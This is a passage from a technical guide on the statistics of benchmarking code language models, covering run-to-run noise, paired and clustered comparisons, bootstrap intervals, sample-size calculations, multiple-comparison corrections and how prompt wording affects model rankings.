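In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A two-point improvement based on one run of each system may therefore be due only to chance.

Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs in one scaffold, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token the model picks. In two runs on a Django problem, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "search" in one run and "check" in the other. The runs went on to use different search commands, and only one fixed the bug. Temperature 0 also lowered the score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the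 scaffolds, which supports Miller's advice not to change the temperature just to reduce noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and a one-point improvement about 36. These numbers account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same problems, so nine runs can show that one system is better on these 500 problems, but not that it would be better on 500 others.

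*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 new software problems. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the difference was not significant. Because the scores already average five runs, adding problems would probably show which model is better sooner than adding runs.

### When a higher average is not better

Averaging enough answers can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of solving each problem and another has a 61% chance, enough answers will show that the second is better. Before looking at the results, the evaluator should decide how large a gap would matter, because a statistically significant difference can still be too small to be useful.

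The model with the higher average also may not be the better choice for someone who can check several answers. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving every problem, while model B always solves half of them and never the rest. B has the higher average, but if tests can reliably identify a correct program, A will eventually solve every problem and B will still solve only half. For such a user, pass@k with a large k is a better measure than pass@1.

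The gap between two models can shrink when a user takes the most common of many answers. If one model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on every problem and another does so 90% of the time, both would get nearly everything right this way. Taking the most common answer works for output prediction, where identical answers are easy to count, but is harder for programs, because two correct programs may look completely different.

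### Several results from one problem

Many results from a shared problem set are not independent. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 problems, each in two task variants with three prompt wordings per variant. That gives 1,200 results, but the model may fail all six versions of a problem that has a tricky rule.

The *design effect* is the factor by which such a correlation increases the variance. For m rows per problem and a correlation r between them, it is

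1 + (m − 1)r.

With six rows per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the 1,200 rows contain as much information as about 343 independent ones. For a model that scores 60%, the naive standard error is √(0.24/1,200), or 1.4 points. The correct figure is √3.5 times as large, about 2.6 points. If the six results for each problem always agreed, the 1,200 rows would contain only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.5 points.

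Miller found effects of this size in real benchmarks. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times the naive one.

The standard error of the gap between two models depends on how strongly the differences, A minus B, are correlated across rows from the same problem. This correlation may be lower than the one between a single model's scores, since a problem that is hard for both models doesn't affect the gap. If every problem has the same number of rows, the evaluator can average A minus B over each problem's rows and calculate the standard error from those 200 averages. This gives the same result as Miller's formula for paired, clustered data, apart from a negligible correction.

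The *bootstrap* is more flexible, and it also works when some problems have more rows than others. It imitates drawing new sets of problems by resampling the ones at hand:

1. Draw 200 problems at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, include all its rows for both models. If a problem appears twice, count all its rows twice.
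3. Calculate the gap between the models.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

With equal numbers of rows, this takes a few lines of Python. Here `diff` is an array with one number per problem, the average of A minus B over its rows:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
n = len(diff)
draws = rng.integers(0, n, size=(10_000, n))
gaps = diff[draws].mean(axis=1)
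low, high = np.percentile(gaps, [2.5, 97.5])
```

*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of their code, resamples whole problems because results for the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. Resampling individual results instead would make the confidence interval too narrow. One of the paper's two competitions has only ten problems, and the paper notes that this leaves the tests with little power, however many languages there are.

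The same resampling can test whether a gap changes between tasks. In each resample, the evaluator subtracts A's lead on generation from its lead on repair. The evaluator then checks whether the interval for this difference across all resamples excludes zero. Unlike a calculation from published averages, this method accounts for any correlation between the tasks. The wordings stay fixed, so the interval doesn't include variance from wording.

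Problems can also be related to one another, for example if they come from the same project. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a large test of general knowledge. Four of the nine gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. When he treated each of the 14 subjects as a cluster of related problems, six of the gaps were too small.

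To estimate how models would do on more problems from the same projects, an evaluator can resample problems within each project. A claim about other projects requires resampling whole projects, and the benchmark must include many of them. SWE-bench draws on only 12 Python projects, so its results are weak evidence about projects in general.

### Choosing the problems

An evaluator who can't run a whole benchmark should draw a random sample and give the same problems to every model. The first 100 problems are a poor choice, because benchmark files are often sorted by source, date or difficulty. In a copy of SWE-bench Verified sorted by project, 100 problems in a row could all come from Django. Gu and colleagues used the bootstrap to check that 800 problems were enough to keep several pairs of models in the right order, then chose CRUXEval's 800 problems at random from a larger pool.

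A *stratified* sample fixes the share of each kind of problem. A stratified sample of 100 from LiveCodeBench's 125 easy, 136 medium and 88 hard problems would contain 36 easy, 39 medium and 25 hard ones, chosen at random within each group. The April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo had very different success rates on the three groups, so stratifying would reduce the standard error of its score from 5.0 to 3.8 points. Stratifying usually helps less when measuring the gap between two models on the same problems, because pairing already removes much of the effect of difficulty. With a stratified sample, the bootstrap should also resample separately within each group.

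If several items come from one problem, the evaluator should sample whole problems and keep all their items. Choosing problems because the models disagreed on them in an earlier run exaggerates the gaps between models without making a paired test more sensitive. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty SWE-bench entries on only the 209 problems that separated the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still couldn't separate any entries ranked next to each other.

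### How many problems a gap requires

A gap that is just large enough to be significant would be missed about half the time in a repeat of the experiment. To detect a true gap δ with 80% probability, the number of problems should be at least

N = 7.85 × (data variance + prediction variance / K) / δ²,

where both variances refer to the paired gap and K is the number of answers each model gives per problem. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection.

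The table applies this to models that score about 60%, for which Wang's rule gives a total paired variance of 0.24. It assumes that a quarter of this variance is data noise, in line with the more cautious end of his HumanEval example.

| True gap | Unpaired, one answer | Paired, one answer | Paired, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 problems | 190 | 75 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 750 | 300 |
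| 3 points | 4,200 | 2,100 | 840 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 4,700 | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 38,000 | 19,000 | 7,500 |

These figures are rough, so an evaluator should replace the assumed variances with estimates from a pilot run. Miller's example, with different assumptions and no prediction noise, requires 969 problems to detect a three-point gap. If the problems come in related groups, the number must be larger.

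For the same number of answers, adding new problems reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. Under the table's assumptions, 1,000 answers per model give a standard error of 1.5 points with one answer to each of 1,000 problems, and 2.2 points with five answers to each of 200 problems. Repeated answers are mainly useful when good problems are scarce, which they usually are.

Kotawala warns of a mistake that halves the estimated number of problems needed. Some calculators, including G\*Power, give the sample size per model for an unpaired test. Multiplying that by one minus the correlation between the models' results counts the noise of only one model. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 problems instead of the correct 1,028.

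### Comparing many models

Sixteen models form 120 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about six significant differences on average. Testing the pairs on several tasks multiplies the number of these false positives.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where each p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed by chance. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m to be significant, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once one fails, that gap and all those after it count as not significant. For three pairs of models with p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two gaps are significant.

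The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the evaluator would have reported if the result had been favorable. An evaluator who ranks 16 models and then tests only the most striking gap should therefore correct for all 120 pairs. If the evaluator planned in advance to compare only two models, they need no correction.

Among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found significant differences between 194 of 435 pairs before Holm's correction and 41 after it. None of the 29 pairs that were adjacent in the ranking differed significantly, even without correction. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 problems and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly without correction. The test can therefore detect differences between adjacent entries if the gaps and the benchmark are large enough.

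These results also give each model a range of possible ranks. If three of 16 models are significantly better than model A and eight are significantly worse, A's rank is between fourth and eighth. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes how to turn Holm-corrected tests into these rank intervals. A wide interval means that the tests couldn't determine whether the model is better or worse than several others, not that they are equal.

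The top score also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that this inflated the leading score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points, from 78.3% to 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. By their method, 13 of the 173 entries belong in the top group.

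### What leaderboards leave out

The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes which problems each entry solved, so anyone can run a paired test. But each entry has only one run, which makes it impossible to separate prediction noise from data noise. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of 134 entries on Verified had a single usable label for the model, so it was often unclear which models were being compared.

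Terminal-Bench requires at least five attempts per problem, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Repeated attempts reduce prediction noise, but Wang points out that the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper left out data noise, which is likely to be substantial with fewer than 100 problems. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications, reports the spread over three runs for closed models but ran open models only once. It notes that the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of its 32 applications.

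An error bar is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which noise it includes. Even correct error bars for two models aren't enough to calculate the error of the paired gap between them, which also depends on how often both models succeed on the same problems. The most useful thing a leaderboard can publish is a table of every model's result on every attempt at every problem.

If only the average scores are available, Wang's rule gives a rough threshold. For two models that score about 75% on the same 500 problems, with one answer per problem, a gap of less than about 3.8 points is probably not significant. The threshold is higher if the reader picked that pair out of a long table.

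## Measuring and reporting variance across prompts

A paired comparison of two models has to allow for data noise, from the choice of problems, and prediction noise, from answers that differ between attempts. The wording of the prompt adds a third source of uncertainty, because another evaluator's template might have produced a different gap between the models. An error bar calculated from one template can't account for this variation.

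A change in prompt wording can alter a ranking only through the *model-by-prompt* effect, the part of the wording's effect that differs between models. Suppose a new template lowers model A from 64% to 59% and model B from 60% to 55%. Both lose five points, so A still leads by four. If B had stayed at 60%, it would now lead by one.

This part can be large. Mizrahi and colleagues asked models to write a word without a certain letter, and changed "excludes" to "lacks" in the instructions. Accuracy fell by 28 points on average for Flan-T5-large and rose by 46 for the larger Flan-T5-XL. Both are small, old models, and current ones may be less sensitive to such changes. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They found no set of templates that worked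 well across models.

### The variance formula with prompts

If two models answer N problems with each of P prompts, K times per combination, the variance of the gap between their average scores is

variance = a/P + b/N + c/(PN) + d/(PNK).

- **a** is the model-by-prompt part. It measures how much the gap, averaged over all problems of this kind, varies from one prompt to the next.
- **b** is the model-by-problem part, which is large if the models are good at different problems.
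- **c** is the interaction of the two. It covers wordings that change the gap on some problems only, such as a phrase that makes one model mishandle empty lists.
- **d** is the prediction noise of both models together.

The formula treats the prompts and problems as random samples from larger sets, so it applies to claims about prompts and problems in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer version for single scores that also covers temperature and the choice of judge model. Messing adapted it from generalizability theory, which psychologists use to decide how many questions and raters a test needs.

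Take an invented example with a = 9, b = 1,225, c = 400 and d = 2,500, all in squared percentage points. The first number means that the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of three points. The others are much larger because they describe single problems, on which one answer scores either 0% or 100%. With a budget of 600 answers per model, an evaluator could choose any of these designs:

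| Design | Part from a | Part from b | Part from c | Part from d | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 200 problems, 3 answers each | 9.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 points |
| 1 prompt, 600 problems, 1 answer each | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 points |
| 3 prompts, 200 problems, 1 answer per combination | 3.0 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 points |
| 10 prompts spread over 600 problems, 1 answer each | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 points |

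In the last design, each problem gets only one of the ten prompts. This gives 600 prompt-problem pairs instead of 6,000, so c and d are both divided by 600.

With one prompt, the first part stays at 9 however many problems the evaluator adds, so the standard error cannot fall below three points. Prediction noise contributes the same amount to all four designs because they all use 600 answers. Repeating a prompt on the same problem is therefore a poor use of those answers while other valid prompts are available. Replacing two of the three repeats with new wordings lowers the standard error from 4.6 to 3.7 points without requiring more answers.

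If only 200 problems exist, the evaluator can still use all ten prompts by rotating them so that each problem gets three. The standard error is then 3.4 points, compared with 3.7 if every problem gets the same three prompts. Using more than ten prompts would help little, since doubling the number would reduce the variance by only 0.45, and someone has to write and check each prompt.

The best design depends on the four numbers. For two models that score about 60%, Wang's rule implies that b, c and d, the noise from sources other than wording, add up to about 2,400, compared with 4,125 in this example. Wording would then make up a larger share of the total.

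Messing compared three ways of allocating a budget on MMLU, using 200 questions and four wordings. The first used a single prompt and asked every question three times. The second also used a single prompt but asked as many different questions as possible. The third used a pilot of 30 questions to estimate the components of the variance, then put the rest of the budget wherever it would reduce the variance most, which meant adding questions until they ran out and then adding prompts.

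At every budget, the method that repeated questions had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the method guided by the pilot. The single-prompt method without repeats stopped improving once it had used all the questions, and at large budgets its error was about twice that of the guided method. Extra prompts helped even though wording had little effect on this test, where average accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% for all four prompts.

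### What error bars miss when they leave out wording

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the invented example, an interval based on one prompt and 200 problems, with three answers each, would contain the true average gap only 86% of the time if it left out a. With 600 problems and one answer each, the figure would be 80%, and with 6,000 problems it would be 40%. Adding problems narrows the interval around the gap for that one prompt, which may differ from the average gap.

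Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had language models grade the answers instead, and calculated intervals from one judge with one prompt. The intervals' coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

In his tests of safety and of political labelling, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the correct error bars were about two to three times as wide. These figures shouldn't be applied to coding tasks scored by running tests, because most of the missing variance in the safety data came from the choice of judge model. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but some wordings affected one judge more than another, which added 12.4%. The figures are more relevant to code review, where a judge model usually gives the grade.

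Messing's result closest to coding comes from a reanalysis of 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals for the benchmark's 89 tasks leave out data noise, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When he accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for every pair.

He counts a scaffold as a kind of prompt because it sets the system prompt, but it also sets the tools and the number of turns, so its effect goes beyond wording. The part of a model's score that depended on how well the scaffold suited it had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared in only one scaffold, the gap between them therefore has a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points, as an estimate of their average gap across scaffolds, even with unlimited tasks.

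A single faulty prompt can also distort these estimates. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded it because it asked for a different answer format. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator who finds high variance between prompts should check for a faulty prompt before concluding that the models are sensitive to wording.

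### Three ways to combine prompts and problems

One design tests each model with every prompt on every problem, as Gao and colleagues did in TREAT with three prompts. Each model gets a score for each prompt on the same problems, so an evaluator can calculate the average gap, the best and worst prompts, and the variance across prompts. The design requires many answers, such as 2,000 from each model for ten prompts on 200 problems.

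The spread of the gaps across prompts overstates the effect of wording because it includes prediction noise. In the invented example, with 200 problems and one answer per combination, the gaps would have a variance of 9 + (400 + 2,500)/200 = 23.5, or a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 3 points from wording alone. If the evaluator ran the same prompt each time, the gap would still have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. It's worth running one prompt twice to see how large this noise is.

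The following code removes the excess. Here `diff` has one row per prompt and one column per problem, and each entry is A's score minus B's in percentage points.

```python
import numpy as np

P, N = diff.shape
by_prompt = diff.mean(axis=1)
by_problem = diff.mean(axis=0)
rest = diff - by_prompt[:, None] - by_problem + diff.mean()
noise = (rest**2).sum() / ((P - 1) * (N - 1))

a = max(0, by_prompt.var(ddof=1) - noise / N)
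b = max(0, by_problem.var(ddof=1) - noise / P)
se = np.sqrt(a / P + b / N + noise / (P * N))
```

`noise` estimates c + d/K. To separate c from d, the evaluator needs at least two answers per combination.

A bootstrap that resamples only problems leaves out the variance from prompt wording, unless each problem has its own paraphrases. For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of each question about a model's behaviour and resampled whole questions with all their versions. Because each question had its own wordings, resampling the questions also resampled the wordings.

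In *MERA Code*, Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of 11 coding tasks with instructions in Russian. Each task has 10 to 20 prompts and between 110 and 2,500 problems. They randomly assigned one prompt to each problem and used the same assignment for every model. If each model had its own random assignment, one might get more of the clumsy prompts, and their effect would no longer cancel when the models are compared.

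This design averages over many prompts with no more runs than a single prompt would need, but it can't show how a model does with a particular prompt. The benchmark's Russian version of HumanEval has 164 problems and ten prompts, or about 16 problems per prompt. A score of 50% on 16 problems has a standard error of about 12 points. The prompts also differ in how much detail they give and in how they specify the output format, so they aren't all paraphrases.

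The evaluator can calculate a standard error for the gap by grouping the problems by prompt. With ten equal groups, the standard error is the standard deviation of the ten groups' gaps divided by √10. It covers all four parts of the variance, because each group has its own prompt and its own problems, but it doesn't separate them. In the invented example, with 60 problems per group, the variance of the ten gaps would be about 78, of which wording accounts for only 9.

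**Estimation from a sample.** Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which tests a model on a small share of the possible combinations and predicts the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ describes how well the prompt works for this model and β how hard the problem is. Psychologists call this a Rasch model and use it for exams, with a student's ability in place of the prompt. If one prompt has θ = 0.5 and another θ = −0.5, the model solves a problem of difficulty 0 with probabilities of 62% and 38%. For a harder problem with β = 2, the probabilities are 18% and 8%.

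The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one of the prompts used least so far, and pair it at random with one of the least-used problems that it hasn't been paired with. Repeat until the budget runs out.
2. Fit θ for every prompt and β for every problem to the results.
3. For each prompt, average the observed results and the predicted probabilities for the untested problems.
4. Sort these averages to estimate how the model's score is distributed over all the prompts.

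More elaborate versions also use features of the prompts, such as the number of line breaks or a numerical representation of their meaning, so that results for one prompt can improve the estimates for similar prompts.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates, using only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median usually took only 200 answers, while estimating the scores of the best and worst prompts took more. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't test the method on code.

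The simple model leaves out most of c by assuming that a better prompt is better for every problem. Coding prompts could easily violate this assumption. For example, a template that makes a model write long explanations might do no harm on short problems but cause it to run out of tokens on long ones. The estimates also describe one model on a fixed set of problems, so the evaluator still has to add the variance from data noise. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same combinations of prompt and problem.

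The table compares the three designs for 200 problems and ten prompts.

| Design | Answers per model | Average gap | Score with each prompt | Prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt on every problem | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fixed prompt per problem | 200 | Yes | Only very roughly | Poorly |
| PromptEval | A few hundred | Yes, if the model fits | Yes, if the model fits | Yes, if the model fits |

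Measuring prompt variance precisely takes many more answers than averaging over prompts. In the invented example, an evaluator would need about 320 problems per prompt just to reduce the noise in the variance between prompts to the size of the wording effect. An evaluator who mainly wants to know which model is better should spread many prompts over many problems. Testing every prompt on every problem makes sense for finding out how much wording matters or which prompt to use.

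### Why three prompts are too few to measure the spread

Suppose model A leads model B by 2, 5 and 8 points on three prompts. The average lead is 5 points and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 1.6 to 8.4 points, which excludes zero.

That interval is too narrow because three values give a poor estimate of the true spread. They have only two *degrees of freedom*, or independent pieces of information about the spread, so the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3. The corrected interval runs from −2.5 to 12.5 points, so A's lead isn't statistically significant, even though A was ahead with every prompt. If all three prompts used the same problems, the interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

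The table shows how quickly this improves with more prompts. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution.

| Prompts | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Half-width of the interval | Plausible true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 × the observed standard deviation | 0.5 to 6.3 × the observed one |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 × | 0.6 to 2.9 × |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 × | 0.7 to 1.8 × |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.5 × | 0.8 to 1.5 × |

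Three prompts are still better than one, since they cut the model-by-prompt part of the variance to a third. But if an evaluator reports only the average score, readers can't tell how much variance remains. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% have the same average as scores of 50%, 61% and 72%. Gao and colleagues give only averages in their main table of results, although one model ranked anywhere from third to eighteenth depending on the prompt. Their appendix does plot the results for each prompt separately.

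### Measuring how far the rankings agree

In this invented example, four models answer the same problems with three prompts. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% (2) | 64% (1) | 59% (2) | 63% | 3.6 | 7 |
| B | 62% (3) | 61% (2) | 60% (1) | 61% | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 70% (1) | 55% (3) | 52% (3) | 59% | 9.6 | 18 |
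| D | 54% (4) | 53% (4) | 49% (4) | 52% | 2.6 | 5 |

The *standard deviation* measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. Model A's scores differ from its mean by 3, 1 and −4 points. The squares of these differences add up to 26, and dividing by 2, the number of prompts minus one, gives 13. The standard deviation is the square root of 13, or about 3.6 points.

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to understand but tends to grow with the number of prompts. For normally distributed scores, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three prompts, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with 100. Ranges from studies with different numbers of prompts therefore can't be compared directly.

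*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four models form six pairs. Between prompts 1 and 2, four pairs keep their order and two switch, because C falls behind both A and B, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau is 0 between prompts 1 and 3, and 0.67 between prompts 2 and 3. A tau of −1, the lowest value, means one ranking is the reverse of the other. If models can tie, the evaluator should use tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

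*Kendall's W* measures the agreement among any number of rankings at once. For m prompts and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

To find S, the evaluator adds up each model's ranks, subtracts the average rank sum from each total, squares the differences and adds the squares. The rank sums here are 5, 6, 7 and 12, with an average of 7.5, so S = 6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 29. W is then 12 × 29/(9 × 60), or 0.64. If every prompt gave the same ranking, W would be 1.

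Each prompt in the example has a different winner, even though a W of 0.64 suggests fair agreement. The agreement comes almost entirely from model D, which is always last. Without it, W falls to 0.11. Including a few weak models can make rankings look stable, so evaluators should also calculate W for the leading models alone.

The number of prompts, m, also affects how W should be interpreted. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three prompts but close to zero for 200. Mizrahi and colleagues used roughly 200 paraphrases per task for their main tests, and W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 across 25 language tasks. The same values from three prompts would indicate less agreement, particularly at the lower end.

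Tau and W ignore the size of the gaps between models. A swap between two models 0.1 points apart, which prediction noise can cause, counts as much as a swap between models ten points apart. To find out how much disagreement is due to noise, the evaluator can run one prompt twice and calculate tau between the two rankings. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that wording affects the ranking.

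### Mean, worst case or best prompt

The right summary statistic depends on how people will use the model. In the example above, A has the highest mean score, B has the highest minimum and C has the highest maximum.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean for developers who want to show how a new model performs across many wordings. The mean also suits a public leaderboard, whose readers will all write their own prompts. It is the easiest of the three to estimate, and the variance formula applies to it directly.

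The worst case matters to a company whose users write their own prompts and are unlikely to improve them. The lowest of a few scores is an unreliable measure because it depends on one prompt and on how many the evaluator tried. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5% quantile, the score that 95% of prompts reach or exceed, to estimate performance for users with no experience of writing prompts. They treat the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a 5% quantile, so it's better to report the lowest score and publish the prompt that produced it.

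A company that will put one fixed template into its product is right to compare models using the best prompt for each. Ranking models by best score instead of average score can change the order completely. On a task about rhyming words, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest best scores, 74% each, but averaged only 17% and 15%, so someone who chose either model for its best score and then wrote an ordinary prompt could expect much lower accuracy.

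The best prompt's score is inflated by luck, like the top score on a leaderboard. If ten prompts are equally good and noise moves each score by a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. With three prompts the excess is about 2.5 points, so a developer who tries more prompts gains an unfair advantage. Each model should get the same number of prompts and the same budget for finding the best one. Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing the chosen prompt on new problems, which removes the excess.

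The top-ranked prompt may change from one sample of questions to another even when most of the ranking is stable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts with three small open models, using five random subsets each of mathematics questions and MMLU. For Phi-3-mini, the prompt rankings on subsets of 200 mathematics questions had an average correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts came first across the five subsets, none more than twice.

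One proposed method is to choose the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its average score minus a penalty for scores that vary between subsets. In tests on a subset left out of the selection, this method did better than choosing by average score in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight, which is weak support for it. It is safer to accept that several prompts may be equally good and choose among them for other reasons, such as length.

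A good prompt can be found without trying every prompt on every problem. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues tested all the paraphrases on ten examples, the best 100 on another ten examples, and the best ten paraphrases on the remaining examples. The early rounds are noisy and may discard the best prompt, but the final choice is usually good enough if many prompts are nearly as good as the best.

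They also offer a combined score for platforms that need both a high peak and steady performance:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean)),

with scores between 0 and 1. In the four-model example, A gets 0.64, C gets 0.62 and B gets 0.61. C overtakes B despite its lower mean and much lower worst score. The combined score isn't the success rate of any actual use of the model, so readers will find it hard to interpret. Reporting the mean and the best score separately is clearer.

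### A model results table

A useful table gives each model's scores and their spread, and the gaps between pairs of models with their uncertainty. The evaluator should choose the main summary before seeing the results and state whether the intervals apply to prompts in general or only to the ones tested. The following example uses invented results for one task, with 300 problems, ten prompts and one answer for each of the 3,000 combinations of problem and prompt.

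| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across prompts | Lowest and highest score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 64.2% | 2.6 points | 60.1% to 68.0% | 1–3 |
| F | 61.0% | 2.2 points | 57.6% to 64.3% | 1–3 |
| G | 59.3% | 4.4 points | 52.0% to 65.6% | 1–4 |
| H | 52.1% | 2.4 points | 48.3% to 55.7% | 3–4 |

The standard deviations include prediction noise. The intervals for the gaps allow for the choice of problems, the choice of prompts and prediction noise.

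| Comparison | Average gap | 95% interval | Prompts on which the first model led |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 3.2 points | −1.6 to 8.0 | 8 of 10 |
| F and G | 1.7 points | −3.3 to 6.7 | 6 of 10 |
| G and H | 7.2 points | 2.2 to 12.2 | 9 of 10 |

Of these three gaps, only the one between G and H is clear. E has the highest mean, but these results don't establish that it is better than F.

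## How far rankings move when prompts are reworded

Published results on coding tasks closely resemble the invented ones for models E to H. Rewording a prompt often swaps the ranks of models with similar scores, but it seldom moves a weak model past a strong one. The main exceptions are tasks where most models score little better than chance.

### Eight tasks with 100 templates each

Pan and colleagues tested ten open models on eight tasks, using all 100 versions of each task's prompt template. The models had between 6.7 and 34 billion parameters and included three sizes of CodeLlama, two general Llama models, two Qwen models, and one each from Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. The table gives Kendall's W for the rankings under the 100 templates. Random rankings would give about 0.01.

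| Task | Items | All ten models | Three CodeLlama models | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input prediction | 800 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Output prediction | 800 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tests for a whole program | 100 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Tests for a given line | 100 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Tests for a given branch | 100 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
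| Tests for a given path | 100 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Defect detection | 100 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Tests from a bug report | 100 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Across all ten models, W is between 0.83 and 0.94 on every task except defect detection. Pan and colleagues attribute this stability to large differences in ability between models of different designs and generations. The seven stable tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because four come from a single test-writing benchmark and two from CRUXEval.

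Templates can disagree on the best model even when W is high. With 100 templates, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two of them. If two templates rank ten models the same way except that first and second place are swapped, third and fourth are swapped, and so on, their rank correlation is still 0.94, as high as any W for the ten models.

Agreement is often lower within a family of models. For a family of two, W has a simple meaning. If one model wins on a share p of the templates and there are no ties, then

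W = (2p − 1)².

For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the W of 0.49 on tests for a given line means that one model won on 85% of the templates. The W of 0.06 on tests from a bug report means that the more frequent winner won on only 62%, so an evaluator who picked one of those templates at random would have had a 38% chance of naming the other model as better. The three CodeLlama models' rankings on defect detection agreed no more than random rankings would.

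Pan and colleagues expected the larger CodeLlama models to beat the smaller ones consistently, so they see these low values as a sign that the benchmarks are unreliable. The models may instead be about equally good at the task, in which case there is no correct order to find. A hundred items are too few to tell which explanation is right, because the standard error of a 50% score is five points. The items were also the first 100 in each benchmark, not a random sample.

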